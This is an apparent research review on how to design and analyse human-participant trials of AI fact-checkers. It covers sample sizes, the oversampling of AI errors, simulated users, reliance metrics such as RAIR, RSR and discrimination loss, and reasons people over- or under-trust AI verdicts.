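If the budget allows, it is better to have at least three fact-checkers rate every claim independently, and to analyse the claims on which they disagree separately rather than drop them. Dropping them makes the scores cleaner but removes many of the claims on which people most need help. On these contested claims, each answer can earn credit equal to the share of fact-checkers who gave it. If two out of three call a claim false, "false" earns two thirds of a point and "true" earns one third. A higher score then means that the AI moved people towards the majority view, which is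 weaker evidence of benefit than a higher score on claims with a clear answer.

Reference verdicts also need a date. When ChatGPT replied "unsure", it often said that it had no information on whether an event had happened. For a breaking story, "unsure" may be the best verdict anyone could give at the time.

Someone also has to turn the AI's prose into a verdict. In DeVerna and colleagues' trial, three researchers independently labelled each ChatGPT reply as true, false or unsure, and they used the majority label. Their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

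### Which arms

A trial needs an arm without the AI, to show what people would have believed anyway. Researchers should also score the AI alone on the same claims, which requires no participants. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call a test in which a person and an AI solve a task together a "centaur evaluation". The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, defines performance as a function f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The person alone is f(0, L), the AI alone is f(K, 0), and the two together are f(K, L). Including time is useful because a tool that raises accuracy but doubles the time per claim may be no better than asking people to take twice as long without it.

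Measuring the AI's accuracy when it works alone is a poor substitute for testing it with people. Chang and colleagues tested 396 exam questions with GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when each model worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored less than 10 points higher than people using Llama. Across questions, the AI's accuracy alone correlated only moderately, at about 0.45, with the accuracy of people using it.

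The trial often also needs an arm in which people get some other kind of help. In Si and colleagues' experiment, explanations looked very useful compared with no help, but hardly more useful than the retrieved passages.

DeVerna and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies with human fact-checks, but the two differed in several ways at once. The human fact-checks were always right. Each began by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, then described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable. Participants in the AI arms knew that the text came from ChatGPT, while those in the human arm knew only that they would see fact-checking information. The researchers also added the human arm at reviewers' request and collected its data in 2024, a year after the control arm's, so participants were not randomly assigned between the human and control arms.

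The trial can't show how much of the 18-point gain came from having human authors. Researchers could measure that by showing the same text labeled "AI" in one arm and "human" in another. They could measure the effect of accuracy by adding an arm in which all of the AI's verdicts are correct, as a later trial did.

### Why the opt-in comparison is not causal

The optional arm tests what happens when a platform offers AI fact-checks that users can ignore. In the belief group, participants opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 fact-checks. Across both groups, about half the participants opened nearly all of them, while the rest opened an average of 7.5.

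DeVerna and colleagues also compared headlines by whether people had opened ChatGPT's reply. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people were 29 points more likely to believe the headline if they had opened the reply. Participants chose which replies to open, so the researchers caution that the comparison doesn't show that opening a reply made people believe the headline. People may have opened replies to headlines they already believed, for example, or those who opened the most replies may have been more credulous to begin with.

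The rest of the data suggests that self-selection explains most of the gap. Participants opened 54% of the replies, so if opening one raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, belief across the optional arm should have been about 16 points higher than in the control arm. After adjustment for age and education, it was only half a point higher. In the forced arm, where everyone saw the replies, belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT had identified as false was 3 points higher than in the control arm, and the difference was not significant.

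To get a causal estimate, researchers have to compare everyone who had the button with everyone in the control arm, whether or not they clicked. Dividing that difference by the share of replies opened gives a rough estimate of the effect of reading a reply, provided that the button has no effect when it isn't clicked. For discernment, this is −0.3 / 0.54, or a loss of about half a point.

### How people meet the AI's answer

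Researchers also have to decide whether participants should answer alone before they see the AI's verdict. Chang and colleagues tried both designs. When participants answered first, the researchers could see how their answers changed. After seeing the AI's verdict, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

Answering before consulting the AI may affect how people use it. People with GPT-4o outscored people with Llama by 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot, but by only 5 points when they had answered first. Perhaps people are reluctant to change an answer they have already given. If real users will see the AI's verdict immediately, a trial should predict real-world results better if its participants do too.

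A trial can show participants saved AI replies or let them talk to the AI live. DeVerna and colleagues saved one reply per headline, so all participants saw the same errors. In a live conversation, the AI's accuracy depends partly on what the user asks. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. It often failed because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out information. A trial with saved replies could therefore overstate how well a chatbot will do with real users.

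### Which participants

Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool, because what people gain from an AI depends on what they already know. DeVerna and colleagues' sample matched the US population on gender, age, race, education and party. Such a sample suits a tool for the general public, but the results might not apply to professional fact-checkers.

People who talk to the AI also speak different dialects. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people carry out customer-service tasks with an AI agent. Among American participants, the agent succeeded in 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A trial that recruits only one of these groups would miss such a difference.

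Participants also need a reason to pay attention. Chang and colleagues paid $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. DeVerna and colleagues told participants in advance to answer "yes" to a headline about a yellow sky that would appear among the others. In the seven arms with usable data, they excluded the 50% to 67% of participants who failed this check.

Excluding so many people probably left a sample more attentive than ordinary users. It could also bias the comparison between arms, because the researchers ran the check after assigning people to arms. In the belief group, for example, 63% of the control arm and 55% of the forced arm failed the check. The researchers found a significant difference in exclusions only between the control and human arms of the sharing group. Running the check before assignment would avoid this bias.

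### Which outcome

When half the claims are true, accuracy and discernment contain the same information, so an 18-point gain in discernment is a 9-point gain in accuracy. The two can differ greatly when the mix is uneven. If 90% of claims are false, someone who rejects every claim is 90% accurate but has no discernment. A tool that just makes people suspicious of everything therefore doesn't raise discernment.

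But discernment stays the same if people become 10 points more likely to believe both true and false claims, even though they now believe more false ones. Researchers should therefore report belief in true and false claims separately. In DeVerna and colleagues' trial, the human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points and hardly changed belief in false ones.

Splitting the results by the AI's verdict also reveals harm that an average can hide. In the forced arm, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The four are a fifth of the true headlines and the two are a tenth of the false ones, so together they lowered discernment by

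0.2 × 12.75 + 0.1 × 9.12 = 3.5 points

Six headlines therefore account for most of the 4.5-point drop.

The first result fits over-reliance, but the second is harder to explain. Participants may have taken "unsure" as mild support, because ChatGPT had called most of the other false headlines false. But belief in the 13 true headlines with "unsure" replies barely changed, so the rise may have had more to do with the two false headlines themselves. Both analyses were exploratory and were not in the plan the researchers had registered in advance.

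A trial for a social-media platform can usefully measure sharing, but asking people whether a headline is true can change what they are willing to share, so DeVerna and colleagues put the two questions to separate groups. In the forced arm, people became 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, and 10 points more willing to share the two false ones on which it gave an uncertain verdict. Human fact-checks raised discernment in sharing by 9 points, half as much as they raised discernment in belief.

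### How many judgements

The number of judgements a trial needs depends on the difference it has to detect. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people were right on 49% of the claims that the AI got wrong when they had no help, and on 35% when they saw its explanations. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 49% to 35%, n is 7.84 × 0.477 / 0.0196, or about 190.

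All 190 judgements have to be of claims that the AI gets wrong, so each arm needs about 870 judgements in total if the AI errs on 22% of claims, and about 9,600 if it errs on 2%. Reaching 9,600 would take 480 people judging 20 claims each.

Detecting the overall rise in accuracy from 59% to 74% takes only about 150 judgements per arm. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that the AI helps on average but much too small to show how it affects people's accuracy when it is wrong. Si and colleagues' experiment had about 70 judgements per arm on the AI's errors, which gives only about a 40% chance of detecting the 14-point fall in accuracy.

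A result that isn't statistically significant can make a meaningful benefit unlikely or leave one possible, depending on the confidence interval. In DeVerna and colleagues' belief group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in discernment was −10.0 to +0.9 points in the forced arm, which makes a gain of more than about one point unlikely. In the optional arm it was −5.5 to +5.0 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

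### Oversampling the AI's errors

Researchers can reduce the number of judgements they need by oversampling the AI's errors. They run the AI on the claims first, then include more of its errors than people would normally see. If a quarter of the claims in the trial are AI errors, each arm needs only 760 judgements to include 190 judgements of errors, whatever the AI's normal error rate.

The researchers then estimate R and W separately and combine them using the AI's normal error rate. Suppose people are right on 90% of claims when the AI is right (R) and 30% when it is wrong (W). If the AI is wrong on 25% of the claims in the trial, their accuracy there is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, or 75%. If the AI normally errs on 2% of claims, their forecast accuracy in normal use is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 89%. The errors in the trial should be a random sample of the AI's real ones, since invented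 errors may be easier to spot, which would make the estimate of W too high.

Reweighting corrects for the mix of claims but not for the effect of that mix on trust. People who notice that the AI is often wrong may start to doubt it, reject more of its correct verdicts and catch more of its errors than ordinary users would. The trial would then underestimate R and overestimate W. Not telling people whether their answers were right should reduce this effect, because they will know only about the errors they spot themselves.

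Another solution is to show each person 19 claims that the AI gets right and, near the end, one that it gets wrong. With 190 people per arm, this takes 3,800 judgements per arm, far fewer than 9,600, and people see the error after a long run of correct verdicts. Researchers with a larger budget could also vary the error rate at random between arms to see how much it affects R and W.

### Repeated people and repeated claims

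The figure of 190 assumes that the judgements are independent. But someone who accepts one wrong verdict may be more likely to accept the next, so ten judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement from each of ten people. If each person judges m of the AI's errors, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is ρ, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of

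1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 360 judgements of errors from 36 people instead of 190 from 19.

Repeated claims cause a similar problem, which seriously weakens DeVerna and colleagues' findings about harm. The 247 people in the forced arm of the belief group made nearly 1,000 judgements of true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, but there were only four such headlines. If the effect of a wrong verdict varies between headlines with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over four headlines has a standard error of 5 points, however many people take part. The trial is good evidence that these wrong verdicts misled people, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much wrong verdicts mislead people in general.

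To make that estimate, researchers would need dozens of different AI errors. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, finding 40 errors means checking about 2,000 of its verdicts. With a very accurate AI, the checking could cost more than recruiting the participants.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the user. In Chang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o at first made too few human mistakes in this role and greatly overestimated people's accuracy. After the researchers trained it on real conversations, its accuracy on new questions had a correlation of 0.63 with that of people using GPT-4o and 0.65 with that of people using Llama. But Llama's accuracy on its own already had a correlation of 0.61 with that of people using it, so simulating the user added little for that model.

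Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested how well simulated users reproduce people's reliance on AI. They used an earlier experiment in which people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The best simulation missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 points. Its predictions of how reliance would differ between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. The simulations used open models from 2024, so newer models may do better.

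However, greater general capability doesn't reliably make a model a better simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found that the models were too cooperative and rated the AI agent too generously. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that played the customer could shift an agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. In a fact-checking trial, an overly cooperative simulated user might accept too many of the AI's verdicts, which would make R look too high and W too low.

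Simulations can also produce effects that don't appear in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Researchers who relied on such a simulation could easily conclude that an AI fact-checker helps when it doesn't.

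Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for exploratory work, but for a confirmatory test they recommend using human data to correct the simulated results. In a simple version, simulated users judge many claims and people judge a sample of the same claims. If the simulated users are 80% accurate overall but score 15 points higher than people on the shared sample, the corrected estimate is 65%. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the simulated answers correlate with the human ones. With a correlation of 0.63, even unlimited simulated data would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 40%.

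*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the AI alone to screen its basic abilities, using simulated users to try out designs quickly, and testing with real people before deployment. For a fact-checker, simulated users could help choose which of ten layouts to trial, but the final estimates of R and W should come from tests with real people.

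## Measuring whether people rely on the AI when they should

When people in a trial score lower with the AI's help than the AI scores alone, they may have followed it too rarely, or often enough but on the wrong claims. To tell which, researchers need to record how people responded to each piece of advice, and preferably what they would have answered without it.

### What questionnaires and agreement rates miss

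Trust is the easiest thing to measure. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. But such ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. Trust scores correlated at 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so they accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425, or about 18% of the variation.

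A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour that lowers accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% (well calibrated) or 80% (overconfident), depending on the group. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the misuse rate was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. The overconfident AI's help raised people's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated AI.

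Trust ratings are more useful when researchers collect them repeatedly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases and rate their trust in the AI after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A rating can therefore give some warning of over-reliance or under-reliance, but doctors rejected most of the wrong diagnoses even when their trust was high.

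The agreement rate, which is the share of claims on which a person's final verdict matches the AI's, does measure behaviour. But it can be the same for a very good user and a very bad one. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false claims, and two readers each agree with it on 80:

| | Correct AI verdicts accepted | Wrong AI verdicts accepted | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
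| Reader A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92% |
| Reader B | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60% |

R and W distinguish these readers by splitting the claims according to whether the AI was right. They don't show whether the AI influenced anyone, because someone who agrees with a correct verdict may have known the answer already. Spillner and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, but when their own first answer differed from the AI's, they switched only 35% of the time.

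### Judging first or seeing the advice at once

In a judge-first protocol, people answer alone, see the AI's verdict and then answer again, so researchers can tell which answers changed. One of Chang and colleagues' two designs follows this protocol.

If people see the AI's advice from the start, researchers get only one answer from each person per claim. Comparing these answers with a control group's gives only the average effect of the advice. If 60% of people judge a claim correctly in both groups, the AI may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have misled as many people as it helped.

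But judging first can also change how people use the advice. It can make them reluctant to switch, and it may also help them notice flaws in the AI's reasoning, because they have already thought about the claim. Spillner and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which judging first reduced reliance. For example, veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for people who made their own judgment before seeing the advice as for people who saw it immediately. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice. But all participants saw the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about only four of them, so the result may not hold for other errors.

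Researchers can't assume, then, that judging first makes people more or less reliant. They can randomly assign participants to judge first or to see the verdict immediately, if the budget allows. If final accuracy differs greatly between the two groups, the switching behaviour may not carry over to users who see the verdict immediately.

### Two ratios for judge-first trials

Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios for judge-first trials. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to a correct AI after a wrong first answer:

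RAIR = wrong first answers corrected by following the AI / wrong first answers where the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong:

RSR = correct first answers kept against the AI / correct first answers where the AI was wrong

Both ratios leave out claims on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a final answer that matches both doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

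Suppose a fact-checker judges 100 true-or-false claims, and changes her answer only when the AI disagrees with her:

| Her first answer and the AI's verdict | Claims | Correct after she sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the fact-checker right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

Her RAIR is 21/30, or 70%, and her RSR is 4/10, or 40%. She judged 75 claims correctly, compared with 60 unaided. Copying the AI would have given her 80, and choosing correctly in every disagreement would have given her 90. She under-relied on nine claims and over-relied on six. She also accepted ten wrong verdicts that matched her own first answers, but the AI didn't cause those mistakes.

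Neither ratio means much without the other, because someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Comparing RAIR with 1 − RSR, the rate at which people abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, shows how well they choose when to switch. The fact-checker switches in 70% of disagreements when the AI is right and in 60% when it is wrong, so she is only slightly better at choosing than someone who switches at random.

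This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half. Among people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means that when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates show that people resisted wrong advice mostly because they resisted advice in general.

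Among people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, RAIR was 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%. The gap between their rates of switching to right answers and to wrong ones was about 8 points, compared with 1.5 points for people who didn't see those words. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people had not simply followed the AI more, because RSR did not fall significantly. However, their test result is compatible with a change in RSR between a fall of about 10 points and a rise of about 5, so it is uncertain whether people's choices improved.

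A score that combines accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice can hide a drop in one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance. People accepted 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without, but they overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns that the higher score isn't evidence that people got better at telling good advice from bad. With these percentages, an average over all the advice would rise as long as the AI was right more than about a third of the time. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR.

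Researchers should therefore report both ratios, with the number of claims used to calculate each. In the 100-claim example, RSR is based on only ten claims, and a more accurate AI would leave even fewer unless the researchers included extra errors.

They should also define their terms, because studies use the same words differently. Srinivasan and Thomason count a failure to switch to the AI's correct answer as under-reliance and a switch to its wrong answer as over-reliance. On true-or-false claims, these rates are 1 − RAIR and 1 − RSR, respectively. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists a scheme in which a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is called "beneficial over-reliance". The review also notes that research on the validity of the competing measures is limited.

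### Following the AI too much or on the wrong claims

The two ratios show which mistakes people made, but not whether they should follow the AI more often or follow it just as often on different claims. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss due to how often people follow the AI from the loss due to which claims they follow it on.

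They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The fact-checker disagreed with the AI on 40 claims and switched on 27, so her reliance level is 67.5%. They then calculate the best score she could get with 27 switches. If she could always tell who was right, all 27 switches would be to correct verdicts, and she would be right on ten of the 13 claims where she kept her own answer. Adding the 50 claims that she and the AI both got right gives 50 + 27 + 10 = 87 correct verdicts.

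Her total loss, compared with the best possible score of 90, is 15 points:

- Reliance loss is 90 − 87 = 3 points, from switching on 27 claims instead of 30.
- Discrimination loss is 87 − 75 = 12 points, from switching on the wrong claims.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a person and an AI together could gain over the better of the two working alone. Here that is 90 − 80, or 10 points, so the losses become 0.3 and 1.2. They add up to more than 1, which means the fact-checker did worse than she would have by copying the AI.

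If she followed the AI in every disagreement, she would score 80, a gain of 5 points, even though her reliance loss is only 3. The reliance loss understates this gain because it is calculated as if she chose perfectly when to follow the AI at her current level of reliance, and she doesn't. For someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad, following a strong AI more often can help more than the reliance loss suggests.

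The best possible score also depends on what people can know. To score 90, the fact-checker must choose the right answer in every disagreement, which is rarely possible. Suppose she can tell only whether a claim falls within her speciality. Ten of the 40 disagreements do, and she is right on eight of them. The AI is right on 28 of the other 30. Her best policy is to trust herself within her speciality and the AI outside it, which gives 50 + 8 + 28 = 86. If she switches to the AI's answer only 27 times, the best score she could expect is 83.4. Her reliance loss is then 2.6 points and her discrimination loss 8.4.

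Because researchers seldom know exactly what people could have worked out, Guo and colleagues calculate two limits. For the upper limit, they assume a person could learn the right choice for every case. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, in which people and AI together did better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations did not raise accuracy further because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main figures use the upper limit, which exaggerates what people could have known, although Guo and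 colleagues say that the lower limit supports the same conclusions. Information about which answers to doubt would probably have helped these participants more than being told the AI's average accuracy.

Another reanalysis covered predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made a judgment before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly reports that interventions that slow people down can reduce reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

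The method can also show that a trial has little chance of demonstrating complementarity. In an older experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even always picking the better of the two answers would have barely improved on the AI alone. Researchers can check for this before the main trial by collecting unaided answers from a small group and comparing them with the AI's.

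### When following a wrong verdict is reasonable

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of claims about chemistry and a reader is right on 60%. The reader thinks one of these claims is true, but the AI calls it false. Nothing about the claim looks unusual, so the reader follows the AI. The claim turns out to be true.

By the outcome, this is over-reliance, because the reader would have been right without the AI. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this way of judging "outcome-graded" and prefer a "strategy-graded" standard. By their standard, reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time. If the reader's errors and the AI's are independent, the AI is right in about 93% of their disagreements:

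(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.93

The reader therefore made a good choice and was unlucky. Someone who overruled the AI in every disagreement would avoid this mistake, but their accuracy would be 60% instead of 95%.

Fok and Weld make two objections to judging reliance by outcomes. First, people can't know whether their reliance was appropriate until they learn the answer. By this standard, a patient who chose the best doctor in the world would have chosen badly if the treatment failed. Second, outcomes can differ even when the available information is identical. If two loan applications look the same and only one borrower repays, following the same advice would be right in one case and wrong in the other.

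They also show that people can rely on an AI perfectly by the outcome standard and still have poor accuracy. For example, two people, Avery and Blake, might sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they answer for themselves when it isn't. Avery is right on 80% of images alone and Blake on 50%, so they score 82% and 55% with the AI. This can happen when people choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, but not when they judge claims as true or false, because anyone who knows that the AI is wrong then also knows the right answer.

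Under the strategy-graded standard, it is hard to decide what the reader should have known. An AI that is right on 95% of claims overall may be much less reliable when it calls a claim true, as GPT-5.4 was on the PolitiFact claims. A reader who had seen those figures should have been warier of its "true" verdicts. If the AI displayed a passage that plainly contradicted its verdict, its average accuracy is a weak excuse for not reading it. The standard could excuse careless readers if researchers count only the AI's track record as available information.

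The two standards are useful for different purposes. A wrong belief can do the same harm whether or not the reader had good reason to hold it, so researchers have to count outcomes to measure harm. But they shouldn't assume that everyone who accepted a wrong verdict showed poor judgement, or aim for an RSR of 100%. Schemmer and colleagues also regard perfect scores as a theoretical goal, because people can't detect errors that follow no pattern. If readers couldn't spot an error, making them more suspicious would mainly lead them to reject correct verdicts. A more accurate AI or better evidence would help them more.

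### When the verdict is wrong but the evidence is sound

An AI fact-checker can quote an accurate passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who reads the passage and reaches the right verdict has made good use of the AI, but measures that compare only verdicts don't capture this well.

In the 100-claim example, the fact-checker and the AI were both wrong on ten claims. If the AI's quoted passages let her correct three of them, her score rises from 75 to 78, but RAIR and RSR don't change, because they leave out claims on which her first answer matched the AI's. The passages may also have convinced her to keep a correct answer on some of the claims where only the AI was wrong, but RSR still counts those cases as self-reliance.

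Fok and Weld point out that a person may reject a correct verdict after noticing that the explanation for it is wrong. This counts as under-reliance when judged by the outcome, although the person was right about the explanation.

To see these differences, researchers need to measure the use of verdicts, explanations and evidence separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* did so and found that people who used the evidence more tended to trust the AI less, while those who used the explanations more tended to trust it more, though both relationships were fairly weak. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust score can therefore come from someone who is using the tool carefully.

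He et al. measured reliance at each step of a fact-check by having people judge the separate parts of a claim using documents the AI had retrieved. People who relied on the AI appropriately for the parts also tended to do so for the final verdict. But when people were asked to consider how useful each document was, they became less accurate and relied on the AI less appropriately, possibly because of the extra mental effort. Recording which passages people open would interfere less, but it wouldn't show whether they had read or understood them.

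## Finding out why people trust the AI too little or too much

A trial can show that people reject too many correct verdicts or accept too many wrong ones, but either problem can have several causes, and a fix for one cause may not work for another. For example, a clearer explanation probably won't persuade someone who rejects correct verdicts because they dislike the company behind the AI.

It also matters whether a remedy helps people tell the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones or just changes how much they trust it overall. The fact-checker in the 100-claim example judged 75 claims correctly. When she and the AI disagreed, she switched to its answer 70% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong. If a remedy raised both rates by 10 points, she would judge 77 claims correctly. If it raised the first rate to 80% and lowered the second to 50%, she would judge 79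 correctly.

Trusting the AI more helped her only because the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If it had been right in 20, raising both rates would have led her to judge two more claims correctly and two others incorrectly. Getting better at telling when the AI was right would have helped her in either case.

### Losing trust after a visible error

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that name. Their participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People seem to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

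In trial data, algorithm aversion shows up when people accept the AI's answers less often after noticing an error, even on claims unrelated to that error. A few recent errors are a poor guide to an AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 71% of the time, like one of the simulated assistants that Srinivasan and Thomason tested. Someone who judges it by its last five answers will see three or more errors about 15% of the time and no errors about 18% of the time, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

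Later work suggests the aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because people may trust algorithms at first and stop once they see mistakes. But seeing results can also build trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined three experiments with trial-level data. When participants had informative signals, they gradually moved towards the answers of an AI that outperformed them.

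People also have to notice an AI's error before it can make them trust the AI less. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Overall, there was no significant difference in how often people agreed with the chatbot when its first answer was right and when it was wrong, but the researchers never told them which answers were right. Algorithm aversion may therefore be more common among experts, who spot more of the AI's mistakes.

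### Relying on memory

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants also wrote down how they had judged the claims. When people saw GPT-3.5's explanation but rejected its correct verdict, they had relied on personal knowledge or a guess in 46.4% of cases. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room for well-behaved inmates at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

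In another 25.0% of cases, the explanation's reasoning was wrong or poor even though its verdict was right. People who rejected the verdict for that reason had noticed a real fault, and urging them to trust the AI more would have discouraged the useful habit of checking its reasoning.

People who saw the Wikipedia passages as well as the explanation misjudged 13% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got right, the same share as people who saw only the explanation. When people had the passages, their mistakes came mostly from misreading the evidence (38.1%) or not having enough of it (28.6%), rather than from faulty memory. For example, GPT-3.5 listed nine Bee Gees tours and correctly concluded that the evidence did not support the false claim that the group went on tour eleven times. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but still judged the claim true.

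These percentages come from few judgements. Given the group's size and accuracy, the 46.4% is based on only about 32 judgements, so its standard error is about 9 points. A larger trial could ask people how well they know each topic before they see the verdict. If memory is the cause, people should reject more correct verdicts on topics they think they know.

### Disliking the source

People may also reject a verdict because of who made the AI. On X, Elon Musk's social network, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The news site Indicator, reporting on the same paper, gives a lower figure of almost 1.4 million.

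Republicans and Democrats preferred different bots. In a social-media thread about the results, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than those from Democratic-leaning accounts. So more favorable ratings for their own side can't explain why Republicans preferred Grok.

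Some caution towards both bots is reasonable. On a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better, and Rand reports 64% for Grok-4. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed in 52.6% of cases. In 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other false. The remaining 33.8% were milder disagreements.

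Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. DeVerna and colleagues had found no significant benefit from ChatGPT's replies, perhaps because GPT-3.5 gave uncertain answers about most of the true headlines.

People's responses to a fact-check split along party lines when the researchers disclosed that it came from Grok, but not when they disclosed that it came from Perplexity. Anyone testing an AI fact-checker can make the same comparison, showing the AI's name to some participants and hiding it from others, to separate dislike of the source from doubts about the verdict.

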